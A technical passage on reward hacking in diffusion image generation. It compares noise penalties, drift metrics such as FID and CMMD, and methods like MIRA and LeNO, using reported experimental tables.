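8. Add the three results with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and subtract a multiple of the total from the reward.

Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the gradient for each component of z.

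The entropy corrects the flaw in the log-density penalty. Minimising the cross-entropy alone would again pull the values to zero, because it contains the average of zᵢ²/2. For individual values, an all-zero latent has a cross-entropy of 0.92 and an estimated entropy of −1.02, while both are about 1.42 for fresh noise. D₁ is therefore 1.94 for the all-zero latent and close to zero for fresh noise.

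Broad shifts double each time the resolution halves, so shifts of +0.1 in two channels and −0.1 in the other two grow to +0.4 and −0.4 at quarter resolution. At that resolution, neighbouring values within a channel are noticeably correlated.

Chang and colleagues tested the penalties on the latent of a cake picture mixed with 50% noise, again without a reward. They tuned the learning rate separately for each penalty and ran 5,000 steps. At quarter resolution, the pair divergence D₂ started at 1.30. The norm and fitted-Gaussian penalties left it at 1.33 and 1.34, as expected, since they ignore patterns. Hwang and colleagues' penalty reduced it to 0.017 and the entropy penalty to 0.011, compared with 0.019 for a random noise sample.

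The entropy penalty can still miss patterns that extend beyond the quarter-resolution neighbourhoods, as it did in one reported test on the noise-free latent of a bat. In wider tests, it generally worked when the starting latent contained at least 25% noise, and it was less effective on checkerboards than on pictures. Noise optimisation normally starts from pure noise, so this failure matters more when editing the latent of an existing picture.

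It is also the slowest of the penalties that Chang and colleagues timed. One evaluation took 15.0 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 for Hwang and colleagues' penalty, 0.46 for the norm and 0.41 for the fitted Gaussian. In a separate test on a 64 × 64 latent, it took 6.0 milliseconds. A ReNO step with SD-Turbo takes about 400 milliseconds, so the extra time hardly matters when the optimiser has to run a generator.

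### How the penalties compare under a reward

Chang and colleagues optimised Aesthetic Score on SDXL-Turbo, another one-step generator, for 200 steps, using 45 prompts of the form "A photo of a [animal]" and four images per prompt. They rescaled the penalties so that their gradients had about the same average size. Their comparison included two penalties that discourage correlations between nearby values, taken from the image-editing methods Pix2Pix-Zero and ReNoise. The CLIP scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

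| Penalty | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images before optimisation | 5.44 | 25.0 | 0.82 | 22.5 |
| None | 7.98 | 19.7 | −0.95 | 18.6 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 6.59 | 22.2 | 0.27 | 19.9 |
| Norm (ReNO) | 6.63 | 21.8 | 0.19 | 19.8 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 7.03 | 21.0 | 0.07 | 19.5 |
| ReNoise | 5.81 | 23.3 | 0.25 | 20.4 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 5.86 | 25.0 | 0.73 | 21.4 |
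| Chang and colleagues | 6.48 | 24.6 | 0.83 | 21.6 |

Without a penalty, Aesthetic Score rose by 2.5 points, but the images matched the prompt much less closely. The norm and entropy penalties are the most informative to compare because they reached similar rewards, 6.63 and 6.48 respectively. The CLIP score fell to 21.8 with the norm penalty but stayed at 24.6 with the entropy penalty, which kept ImageReward at its original level. PickScore still fell by almost a point, so some of the gain in Aesthetic Score probably came from changes that lowered quality.

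Hwang and colleagues' penalty kept the CLIP score at 25.0 but limited the gain in Aesthetic Score to 0.42. A smaller weight on their penalty might have given a higher reward while reducing quality about as much as the entropy penalty did, and we can't rule this out from the table.

The results also depend on the generator and the prompt. On SD-Turbo with the shorter prompt "A [animal]", the entropy penalty raised Aesthetic Score only from 6.12 to 6.20, while ImageReward fell from 0.35 to −0.33. With Hwang and colleagues' penalty, Aesthetic Score ended at 5.87, lower than before optimisation.

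A second experiment on SDXL-Turbo minimised brightness for 12 prompts of the form "A photo of a white [animal]".

| Penalty | Brightness (lower is better) | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images before optimisation | 0.504 | 28.0 | 1.18 |
| None | 0.021 | 18.6 | −2.28 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.005 | 19.4 | −2.23 |
| Norm (ReNO) | 0.008 | 20.4 | −2.12 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.070 | 23.0 | −1.58 |
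| ReNoise | 0.108 | 27.1 | −0.10 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 0.228 | 28.2 | 0.93 |
| Chang and colleagues | 0.270 | 27.9 | 1.04 |

The norm and fitted-Gaussian penalties failed, since their images ended up almost black. The other rows are harder to rank because they reached different rewards. The two penalties with the best ImageReward also darkened the images least, so they may have scored well only because they changed the images less. A fair comparison would stop every run at the same brightness, such as 0.27, and then compare the held-out metrics. The problem is worse on SD-Turbo, where the entropy penalty had the best ImageReward but lowered the brightness only from 0.499 to 0.481.

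Neither table includes Tang and colleagues' penalty, but Hwang and colleagues compared it with their own, using FLUX as a one-step generator. They optimised Aesthetic Score for 500 steps and used HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out metrics. Without a penalty, the held-out metrics fell steadily as Aesthetic Score rose. Hwang and colleagues' penalty gave higher Aesthetic Scores and held-out metrics than Tang and colleagues' at every checkpoint.

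But this comparison may underestimate Tang and colleagues' penalty. Hwang and colleagues rescaled each penalty's gradient to match the reward gradient and gave every penalty a coefficient of 2. Rescaling makes even a very small penalty gradient large, which removes much of the benefit of a penalty that barely affects ordinary noise. A single coefficient may also suit some penalties better than others. Hwang and colleagues' penalty reached the highest reward in their own experiment but one of the lowest in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which used a reimplementation with different settings.

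### Choosing a penalty and its weight

For a one-step generator, the entropy penalty has the best evidence because it kept more quality than the norm penalty at a similar reward. Hwang and colleagues' penalty is simpler and worth testing on the same prompts. The norm penalty may be enough for a short run with several rewards, as in ReNO, but is a poor choice for a long run or a reward that contradicts the prompt.

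Tang and colleagues' penalty is the only one of these that its designers tested on the noise of every step of a many-step stochastic sampler. Adding a few deliberately chosen orderings to its random shuffles, as with P(z), could improve it, but this would need testing.

The right weight γ depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the reward rises by g for each unit of uniform shift δ, and we use Tang and colleagues' penalty with k = 2. If we ignore the region where the penalty is zero, the optimiser maximises gδ − γnδ²/4, so it stops at δ = 2g/(γn). Multiplying the reward by 10 makes the shift 10 times larger unless γ is also multiplied by 10. A weight that works for brightness is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for PickScore. Weights don't transfer between penalties either. Chang and colleagues had to multiply the fitted-Gaussian penalty by 4,700 relative to the norm penalty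 to make their gradients similar in size.

Tang and colleagues recommend tuning γ for each reward and type of prompt on a few samples and a few optimisation steps. One way to do this is:

1. Choose about 20 combinations of prompt and seed, and a held-out metric that suits the task.
2. Optimise them without a penalty and with several values of γ, each about three times the last. Save the noise and the image every few steps.
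3. For each γ, plot the held-out metric against the reward, and compare the curves at the same reward rather than after the same number of steps.
4. Take the smallest γ that keeps the held-out metric acceptable at the reward the user needs, and stop later runs when they reach that reward.
5. Test the final noise with a statistic that the penalty doesn't include, and look at the images.

If the held-out metric falls at the required reward for every γ, a different noise penalty may help. But the image can also drift while the noise looks typical, in which case the user has to measure and limit the drift in the images themselves. Zhai and colleagues argue that penalising the noise is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

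## Testing whether the generated outputs have drifted

Tests on the noise can miss drift in the images, so users also need to check the images. The image checks work on retrained models too. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least effort and leave human judges until last.

### Match to the prompt

Computing the CLIP score takes one pass through a network per image and catches the most obvious failures, such as a white duck generated for the prompt "black duck". Zhai and colleagues ran noise optimisation with Tang and colleagues' noise penalty on 45 animal prompts. The average Aesthetic Score reached 9.04, but the CLIP score (cosine similarity times 100) was 22.96, compared with 24.07 for best-of-50.

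The CLIP score often misses damage that leaves the subject recognisable. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning to maximise GenEval accuracy. Without a penalty on drift, the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. HPSv3, a newer human preference score, fell from 9.70 to 6.73, yet the CLIP score rose slightly, from 28.2 to 28.4. ImageReward may be a better check. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) cites experiments in which ImageReward agreed with human rankings better than the CLIP score did and separated images more clearly.

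If the CLIP score is added to the objective, it becomes useless as a check, because the optimiser can then exploit its errors too. The user then needs a different kind of check, such as an object detector.

### Held-out rewards

A held-out reward can reveal that an optimiser has exploited a peculiarity of the reward it was given. If PickScore falls while Aesthetic Score rises, at least one of them is inaccurate on the new images. If both rise, the images may still not have improved, because both scores build on CLIP and may share its flaws.

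Using a held-out reward to choose settings can bias its scores, even if it is never part of the objective. If someone tries 20 equally good penalty weights and keeps the one with the highest PickScore, its score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average, because it is the largest of 20 noisy measurements. This is best-of-N applied to settings instead of images. One metric should therefore stay unused until all the settings are final.

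### Distance between batches

Scores for individual images don't show whether the whole collection has changed. The most common measure of that is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It converts each image into 2,048 features with a classifier called Inception, fits a Gaussian to each batch, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each batch's features. Any two batches with the same mean and covariance get an FID of zero, however different they look.

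An optimiser can easily lower FID without making images look real. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) started from 512 images of pure noise and changed their pixels until the mean and covariance of their features were close to those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7. A batch of 512 held-out real photographs scored worse, at 58.6.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed an alternative called CMMD, which compares CLIP embeddings and does not assume that they are Gaussian. For embeddings x from one batch and y from the other, it is

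CMMD = 1,000 × [average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)],

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), with σ = 10.

The first two averages run over pairs of different images within a batch. The kernel k is close to 1 for similar images and smaller for dissimilar ones, so CMMD is large when images resemble their own batch more than the other batch. Two batches from the same distribution have an expected CMMD of zero, so individual estimates can be slightly negative.

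*Rethinking FID* compares CMMD and FID with human judgements of pictures from Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in several rounds. Stopping the refinement early gave a worse version of the model. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters compared a pair of pictures, one from each version, made with the same seed. They preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons. Lower scores are better on both metrics. CMMD matched the raters' preference, with 0.721 for the full model and 0.951 for the early-stopped one, but FID gave the opposite ranking, with 21.40 for the full model and 18.42 for the early-stopped one. FID also needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable estimate, while CMMD was stable with far fewer.

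What CMMD measures depends on the reference batch. Jayasumana and colleagues used real photographs, so their comparison tests realism. To measure drift, the reference batch should come from the pretrained model, with the same prompts and sampler settings but different seeds. Zhai and colleagues did this with 900 Stable Diffusion v1.5 images, 20 per prompt, and found that images from noise optimisation had drifted further than those from their own method.

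CMMD compares images without their prompts, so it can miss outputs that no longer match what was asked for. If every "black duck" came out white and every "white duck" black, the CMMD score for a batch with equal numbers of both would not change. CMMD also depends on what CLIP can represent, and *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated X-rays and scans, points out that CLIP was trained on natural images.

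The kernel is also very wide. Suppose the embeddings have length 1, as in a cosine similarity. Two of them are then at most 2 apart, far less than σ, and k is almost a linear function of their cosine:

k ≈ 0.99 × (1 + cos/100).

The average cosine between two batches is the dot product of their average embeddings, so CMMD is approximately 10 times the squared distance between those averages. Any change that doesn't move the average embedding adds at most about 0.1 to CMMD. CMMD might therefore barely increase if a batch kept only the two extremes of a range of pictures.

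Chen measured such blind spots for other distances, using batches of 200 feature vectors from real photographs. When he pulled one batch 5% closer to its mean, a mild loss of variety, FID detected the change in 8% of trials and KID, which uses a polynomial kernel on the same features, detected it in 6%. Chance alone would give 5%. But KID detected a shift in one direction in 97% of trials, and FID detected the loss of two out of ten image classes in 93%. Chen's own measure, ZID, combines six statistics. It detected the mild loss of variety in 97% of trials, but detected missing classes less often than FID.

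A distance also needs a baseline, because even two batches from the same model never match exactly. Chen uses a permutation test, which works for any distance:

1. Compute the distance between the optimised and reference batches.
2. Pool the images, assign them at random to two new batches of the same sizes, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the original.
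4. The p-value is (1 + count)/(B + 1).

With 499 shuffles, the ZID p-value was 0.002, the smallest possible, for the optimised noise images and 0.328 for the held-out photographs. For generated images, the user should shuffle only among images with the same prompt.

A small p-value means that the distribution has changed, but any successful optimisation changes it, including best-of-N. To judge whether the change is large, the user can compare it with the distance that best-of-N produces at the same reward, if best-of-N can reach that reward.

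Any of these distances stops being a useful test for drift once it is part of the objective, as Chen's noise images show for FID. CMMD is probably no safer, because an optimiser would mostly have to match one average embedding.

### Disagreement among reward models

Comparing several rewards on the same image can identify which images to distrust. Raw scores have different units, so He and colleagues compare ranks. They define an image's disagreement as the fraction of its batch that it beats under the optimised reward, minus the average fraction it beats under two other rewards, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of its batch on the optimised reward but only 30% and 50% on the others has a disagreement of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The images this measure flagged during training had high rewards but very low held-out scores. He and colleagues use the measure to decide which images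 to penalise.

A large disagreement can also be harmless. A plain sign with perfectly legible text should rank higher for legibility than for beauty.

A worse problem is that ranking within the batch may miss drift that all the images share. If there are no ties, the average rank is the same under every reward, so the disagreements in a batch always sum to zero. Ranking each optimised image against a fixed batch from the pretrained model would fix this.

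Optimising the average of all the rewards, or penalising disagreement directly, favours images on which the reward models agree. This removes errors specific to one model but leaves errors the models share, which disagreement can no longer reveal.

### Human and model judges

Human judges can notice problems that no metric was designed to measure. Zhai and colleagues showed 100 volunteers two images in random order and asked which they would rather receive for a given prompt, weighing faithfulness against beauty. Zhai and colleagues' method won 80.3% of comparisons against noise optimisation, with an answer of "neither" or "both" counted as half a win for each method.

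They also used GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, as a judge. On the animal prompts it gave almost the same figure, 80.0%. When GPT-4o compared noise optimisation with the unoptimised model, it preferred the optimised images for only 42% of the prompts, although their Aesthetic Score had risen from 5.37 to 9.04. With 45 prompts, 42% isn't clearly below half, but there is no sign of the improvement you would expect from the higher score.

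A model judge's verdict depends on its prompt. GPT-4o's prompt told it to avoid overly vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and completely white or black images, which are typical faults of noise optimisation. The judge may miss faults the prompt doesn't list. If an optimiser uses the verdict as its reward, it can exploit the judge's errors as it would those of any other learned reward.

People are harder to optimise against because they are slow and provide no gradient, but repeatedly tuning settings on their votes has the same selection effect as tuning on a held-out metric. Neither kind of judge can detect lost variety by comparing one pair of images at a time. They need to see a grid of images for the same prompt.

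### Why the likelihood of one image is a poor test

A more direct test would reject any image whose likelihood under the pretrained model is too low, but this fails even for models whose likelihood can be calculated exactly.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood it gave to new CIFAR-10 pictures and to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gives a typical house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than it gives a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

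They found the same effect in two other kinds of generative model and in other pairs of datasets, but it did not always hold when the datasets were swapped. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. They attribute the gap partly to the variance of the data. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 images, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution, much as the all-zero vector lies at the centre of a Gaussian.

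Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, look for the images that diffusion models assign the highest density. Finding the exact peak takes too much computation, so they approximate it. They run the stochastic sampler normally down to some noise level, then finish with the same update but without adding fresh noise. In the notation of noise optimisation, this sets all the remaining zₜ to zero.

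The resulting images nearly always had a higher likelihood than ordinary samples. They were blank when the random noise stopped at a high noise level, cartoon-like at a moderate level and blurry at a low level, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a dataset of face photographs, the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, and blurring a picture raised its likelihood. A picture's likelihood therefore depends mostly on how little detail it contains.

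*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether the likelihood is typical rather than high. The user computes the average log-likelihood of ordinary images and flags a batch whose average is too far above or below it. The variation among random batches of ordinary images sets the threshold. The test catches the house numbers because their likelihood is too high, and the paper reports success on several of the difficult dataset pairs from 2018.

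However, the test still reduces each image to one number. If that number mostly measures detail, a white duck with as many feathers and ripples as a black one will pass.

### One image or a batch

A single odd image may be a rare but legitimate sample from the pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model gives a duck a top hat once in 1,000 images. One such duck is weak evidence of drift, since a batch of 50 images has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one. The chance of five or more is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a batch with that many would be strong evidence of drift.

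The conclusion also depends on the method. Best-of-50 can make top hats up to 50 times as common, or one image in 20, so a batch of 50 winners could contain five by chance even within that limit. The batch must include every image from the run, because a user who picks favourites adds another round of selection.

Batches also make small shifts visible. If optimisation moves a score by half its usual standard deviation, no single image will look unusual, but the average score of 100 images will be five standard errors from the pretrained mean.

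### Comparing methods and deciding when to stop

A set of checks is only convincing if the user chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise it is easy to find some metric that improved. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose the prompts, seeds and checks, and write down the lowest acceptable value for each check. Reserve one held-out metric for the final result.
2. Generate two reference batches from the pretrained model. The differences between them show how much each check varies without any optimisation.
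3. Save checkpoints and plot each check against the reward, as when tuning a noise penalty. Compare methods at the same reward.
4. Stop at the last checkpoint before a held-out metric falls below its acceptable value, or more than two standard errors below its best value so far.
5. Have people look at the images from that checkpoint, then compute the reserved metric.

The standard error in step 4 should be calculated from the change on each prompt. If these changes have a standard deviation of 1.0 across 200 prompts, the standard error is 1/√200 ≈ 0.07, so a drop of 0.14 (two standard errors) is enough to stop.

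As with the noise penalties, a method may look safer only because it optimised less. Zhai and colleagues' method had a higher CLIP score than noise optimisation, 25.96 against 22.96, but it raised Aesthetic Score only to 5.65. They acknowledge that stopping early gives higher CLIP scores and lower rewards. A fairer comparison would also stop noise optimisation at an Aesthetic Score of 5.65.

### A worked example

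The GARDO paper by He and colleagues reports enough values to apply this procedure to one of its runs. They retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in pictures, using the accuracy of a text-recognition program as the reward. GARDO, their method, penalises drift only in selected images. The table leaves out Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and a measure of diversity. These aren't fully held out, because GARDO uses the two rewards and a similar diversity measure during training.

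| Model | Text accuracy (the reward) | CLIP score | PickScore | HPSv3 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.58 | 28.2 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 0.63 |
| GARDO, 600 steps | 0.92 | 28.7 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 0.65 |
| GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 28.7 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 0.60 |
| No penalty, 600 steps | 0.93 | 27.9 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 0.52 |

For the first 600 steps, text accuracy rose by 0.34 and no held-out metric fell. Over the next 800 steps, it rose by only another 0.04, while PickScore, HPSv3 and GenEval all began to fall. The CLIP score alone would not have revealed this decline. A user who wanted no loss of quality would keep the model from step 600.

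This reading is tentative because the curve has only three points and no standard errors. The real peak could lie anywhere between the start and step 1,400, and the small declines could be partly noise. The choice of model also depends on the acceptable minimum. A user who judged only by a minimum HPSv3 score of 9.5 could have kept the later model, which scored 9.51.

The comparison with the unpenalised run is much clearer. At 600 steps, the two runs had nearly the same text accuracy, 0.92 and 0.93, but HPSv3 was 9.75 with GARDO and 8.11 without a penalty. With GenEval as the reward, both runs scored 0.95 on GenEval, but HPSv3 was 9.27 with GARDO and 6.73 without a penalty. Both runs lost some quality as measured by HPSv3, but GARDO lost far less.

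A third run on the text task used a weak, uniform KL penalty. After 600 steps, its HPSv3 was 9.89, higher than GARDO's, but its text accuracy was only 0.86. These values can't show which method is better, because GARDO might have had the same HPSv3 when its text accuracy passed 0.86.

### What drift tests can't find

Drift tests measure how far outputs have moved from the pretrained model's, even where the pretrained model was wrong. When a prompt asked for ten objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the correct number in about 1% of attempts. After He and colleagues retrained it on prompts with one to nine objects, it drew ten in 38% of attempts. A drift test sensitive to the number of objects would flag this improvement as drift.

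The opposite error is harder to discover. If a reward favours a fault that the pretrained model often produces, the optimised images can all be ordinary for that model and still be bad. Suppose 30% of the pretrained model's images of people have a malformed hand, and optimisation raises the share to 45%. With 100 images in each batch, even someone who knew to count malformed hands would see a difference of only about 2.2 standard errors. A general distance such as CMMD may be insensitive to hands.

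If the optimised images have the same distribution as the pretrained ones, no comparison between the two can tell them apart, however poor both are. Hong and colleagues' results on artifacts suggest a real risk of hacking that such comparisons miss, since Aesthetic Score slightly favoured the damaged image in their pairs. To find such faults, someone has to check the images directly for problems such as malformed hands, and compare them with what the user wanted instead of with what the model usually draws.

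## Penalising drift in the generated image

Zhai and colleagues claim that penalties on the noise can't prevent reward hacking, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, aims to limit drift in the image instead. Volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to those made by noise optimisation, but MIRA's rewards were mostly much lower. It is also doubtful whether its penalty measures drift.

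### How MIRA works

MIRA takes gradient steps on the noise, as noise optimisation does, but subtracts a penalty from the reward. Write z₀ for the starting noise, z for the current noise, and p(x | z) for the distribution of images that can develop from z. The objective is

r(x) − β · KL(p(x | z) ‖ p(x | z₀)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is the set of images that could develop from one particular starting noise, which is much narrower than the pretrained distribution.

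This KL divergence is intractable, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with a surrogate. They bound it by the divergence between whole denoising paths, and then rewrite the probability of each step using the score s, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the latent. Up to a constant factor, this gives

drift ≈ average of Σₜ σₜ² · (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²),

where σₜ is the standard deviation of the fresh noise at step t. The algorithm has four steps:

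1. Generate an image from z₀ and record S₀, the sum of σₜ²‖s‖² along its path.
2. Generate an image from the current z, and record its reward r and its own sum S.
3. Take a gradient step on z to raise r − β(S₀ − S).
4. Return to step 2 until the gradient steps run out.

### Results

The main experiments compared MIRA with noise optimisation, including Tang and colleagues' noise penalty, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 45 animal prompts. Each run took 50 gradient steps and optimised the noise of all 100 denoising steps.

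The CMMD from the 900 reference images was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for noise optimisation. The surrogate drift also stayed near zero for MIRA, but this is weaker evidence because MIRA optimises the surrogate.

MIRA's 80.3% win rate among volunteers was for animal pictures optimised for Aesthetic Score. Its advantage was smaller on newer generators, where the methods optimised HPSv2 on a more varied set of 50 prompts. MIRA won 55.75% of comparisons against noise optimisation on SDXL, and 63.35% against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo. If volunteers mostly agreed about each prompt, 50 prompts would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the SDXL result could be due to chance.

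The table shows the average rewards on the animal prompts, with each reward optimised separately.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.04 | 5.37 | 0.278 | 20.39 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 0.321 | 21.37 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Noise optimisation | 5 | 9.04 | 0.287 | 25.57 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
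| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 0.285 | 21.16 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Best-of-50 beat MIRA on all three learned rewards in a third of the time. MIRA scored much higher on brightness and darkness, which require images that the pretrained model rarely generates.

Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with four sampling methods, giving MIRA the same time per prompt as each method. GPT-4o judged the images. The table includes CoDe, which denoises several candidates for a block of steps, keeps the best and repeats.

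| Competitor | MIRA's win rate, Aesthetic Score | MIRA's win rate, darkness | MIRA's win rate, brightness | Competitor's peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering, 16 particles | 57.8% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 20.6 GB |
| DAS, 8 particles | 37.8% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 23.9 GB |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 55.6% | 73.3% | 77.8% | 24.5 GB |
| Best-of-50 | 53.3% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 2.6 GB |

With 45 prompts, the standard error is about 7.5 points. On Aesthetic Score, MIRA lost to DAS and was not clearly better than any of the other methods. It won easily on brightness and darkness, partly because GPT-4o was instructed to favour the higher reward as long as the image still matched the prompt. MIRA needs about 9 GB of memory, less than half of what the particle methods and CoDe need.

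### Small drift or little optimisation

On Aesthetic Score, MIRA's low drift may simply reflect how little it changed the images. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, best-of-50's gain of 0.74 implies a standard deviation of about 0.33, as do the gains Zhai and colleagues report for best-of-30 and best-of-40. Best-of-3 should then gain about 0.28, as much as MIRA did. It would take about 7 seconds instead of 5 minutes, and its KL divergence from the pretrained distribution would be at most 0.43 nats.

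Noise optimisation may match MIRA's rewards after only about a minute. Tang and colleagues report that, with their penalty, it averages 5.75 on Aesthetic Score, 0.285 on HPSv2 and 21.25 on PickScore after one minute, although the two papers used different prompts and sampler settings. Stopping at that point might give images as good as MIRA's.

This concern has a precedent in retrained models. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* found that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards.

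On darkness, by contrast, MIRA changed the images a lot. Best-of-50's gain implies a standard deviation of about 0.12, so MIRA's gain of 0.81 is nearly 7 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumption, a shift of that size requires a KL divergence of at least 23 nats, compared with 33 for noise optimisation. The real scores may not follow a bell curve so far out, but near-zero drift is implausible. GPT-4o still chose MIRA's darkened images over the unoptimised ones for 89% of prompts, and over those from noise optimisation for 64%. MIRA may therefore preserve a picture's subject even when the picture has drifted a long way.

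Zhai and colleagues found that the reward of noise optimisation rose when they used more denoising steps with the same number of gradient steps, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. They read this as another sign of hacking. But each extra denoising step also adds 16,384 noise components to optimise, so the reward could rise faster without any hacking.

### Distance from the starting noise

The theoretical case for MIRA rests on Proposition 1 of the paper, which states that closeness in noise space does not imply closeness between the image distributions. The proof uses a one-dimensional model in which each denoising step multiplies the current value by θ, with |θ| > 1, and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. After T steps, the divergence between the outputs from two starting values z₁ and z₂ is

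KL = θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1)) · (z₁ − z₂)².

Choosing a large θ can make the factor in front as large as we like, but a trained model has fixed weights. For any fixed θ, the divergence goes to zero as z₁ approaches z₂. It also falls slightly with more steps. With θ = 2, σ = 1 and starting values 0.01 apart, it is 0.0002 nats after one step and 0.00015 after fifty. For any particular model of this kind, noise values that are close together therefore give outputs that are close together, although no single constant works for all such models.

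The paper's pictures are better evidence that real samplers can amplify small changes. But a large change in the image isn't necessarily drift. A small step from one ordinary noise vector to another may change the picture from one black duck to a different black duck, and both are normal samples.

Proposition 1 also doesn't apply to Tang and colleagues' penalty, because that penalty doesn't depend on the distance from the starting noise. Two independent latents are about 181 apart, yet the penalty is small for both. Adding 0.1 to every component moves a latent by only 12.8, but the penalty is large because fresh noise would almost never have a mean near 0.1.

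### Limiting the noise distribution limits the image distribution

For whole distributions, a limit on the noise does carry over to the images. Let q be the distribution of optimised noise and p the standard Gaussian, and let q_M and p_M be the distributions of the images that the generator M makes from them. The data-processing inequality gives

KL(q_M ‖ p_M) ≤ KL(q ‖ p).

The proof splits the divergence of the pair (z, M(z)) in two ways:

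1. Since z determines the image, adding the image to z adds no divergence. The divergence of the pair is therefore KL(q ‖ p).
2. The divergence of the pair also equals the divergence of the images plus the average divergence of the noise given the image.
3. The average in step 2 can't be negative, so the divergence of the images is at most KL(q ‖ p).

This holds however sensitive M is to small changes in its input. The two sides are equal if the optimiser leaves unchanged the relative probabilities of noise vectors that produce the same image. Reweighting the Gaussian by exp(r(M(z))/α) satisfies this condition, because the reward depends on z only through the image. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) shows that noise reweighted this way produces exactly the tilted distribution of images. An exact KL penalty on the noise therefore has the same optimal distribution of images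 as an exact KL penalty on the images.

KL(q ‖ p) is difficult to compute in practice. Eyring and colleagues train a network f that adds a correction f(z) to fresh noise z, and approximate the divergence by the average of ‖f(z)‖²/2. This is accurate only if the correction changes slowly as z changes. For example, if the network shrank every 16,384-component latent by 5%, the divergence would be 42 nats, but the penalty would be only 20.

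Their experiments suggest the approximation is still useful. They trained the one-step generator SANA-Sprint to make redder pictures, once by changing its weights and once by correcting its noise. Correcting the noise made the pictures redder without a significant fall in ImageReward, while changing the weights moved them much further from the model's usual output. With the four rewards used in ReNO, the noise correction raised GenEval accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75.

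LeNO, the method that Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, propose, replaces the approximation with a true upper bound. It adds a learned correction and some fresh Gaussian noise to z, then rescales the result to the original norm. If the correction is zero, the output is still exactly Gaussian, because its direction is uniformly random and its norm hasn't changed. Applying the data-processing inequality to z and the added vector then gives

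KL(q ‖ p) ≤ average of ‖correction‖² / (2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. At σ = 0.2, which worked best in one of their tests, a correction of length 0.4 gives a bound of 2 nats. The bound becomes useless as σ approaches zero, so the added randomness is essential.

Separate LeNO corrections for SDXL-Turbo raised Aesthetic Score from 5.34 to 5.46 and ImageReward from 0.76 to 1.02. Kim and colleagues found no evident reward hacking in held-out metrics or in the variety of images. But the gains were modest compared with best-of-N, which reached 5.71 and 1.20 with 800 images per prompt, so the result doesn't show whether reward hacking would appear under stronger optimisation.

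A KL limit is also weaker than the N-fold cap of best-of-N sampling, because it allows a large increase in one rare failure if the other images barely change. Suppose the pretrained model draws a white duck for "black duck" once in 10,000 attempts. A KL divergence of 2 nats allows up to 28% of the optimised images to show white ducks. Best-of-19 sampling has the same divergence, but at most 0.19% of its images can show one.

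### Typical noise can produce a rare image

Tang and colleagues' penalty tests individual noise vectors and doesn't measure KL(q ‖ p), so the data-processing inequality doesn't justify it. Such tests miss some atypical noise, and they can also pass noise that produces a rare image.

Suppose a test rejects fresh noise with probability δ, and the pretrained model produces a certain kind of image with probability a. At most a fraction δ/a of the noise vectors that produce this kind of image fail the test, because the vectors that both fail and produce it have a total probability of at most δ. If the test rejects one fresh vector in a trillion and the model produces this kind of image once in a billion draws, at least 99.9% of the vectors that produce it will pass. A stricter test might catch more of them, but only if its statistic is related to the image.

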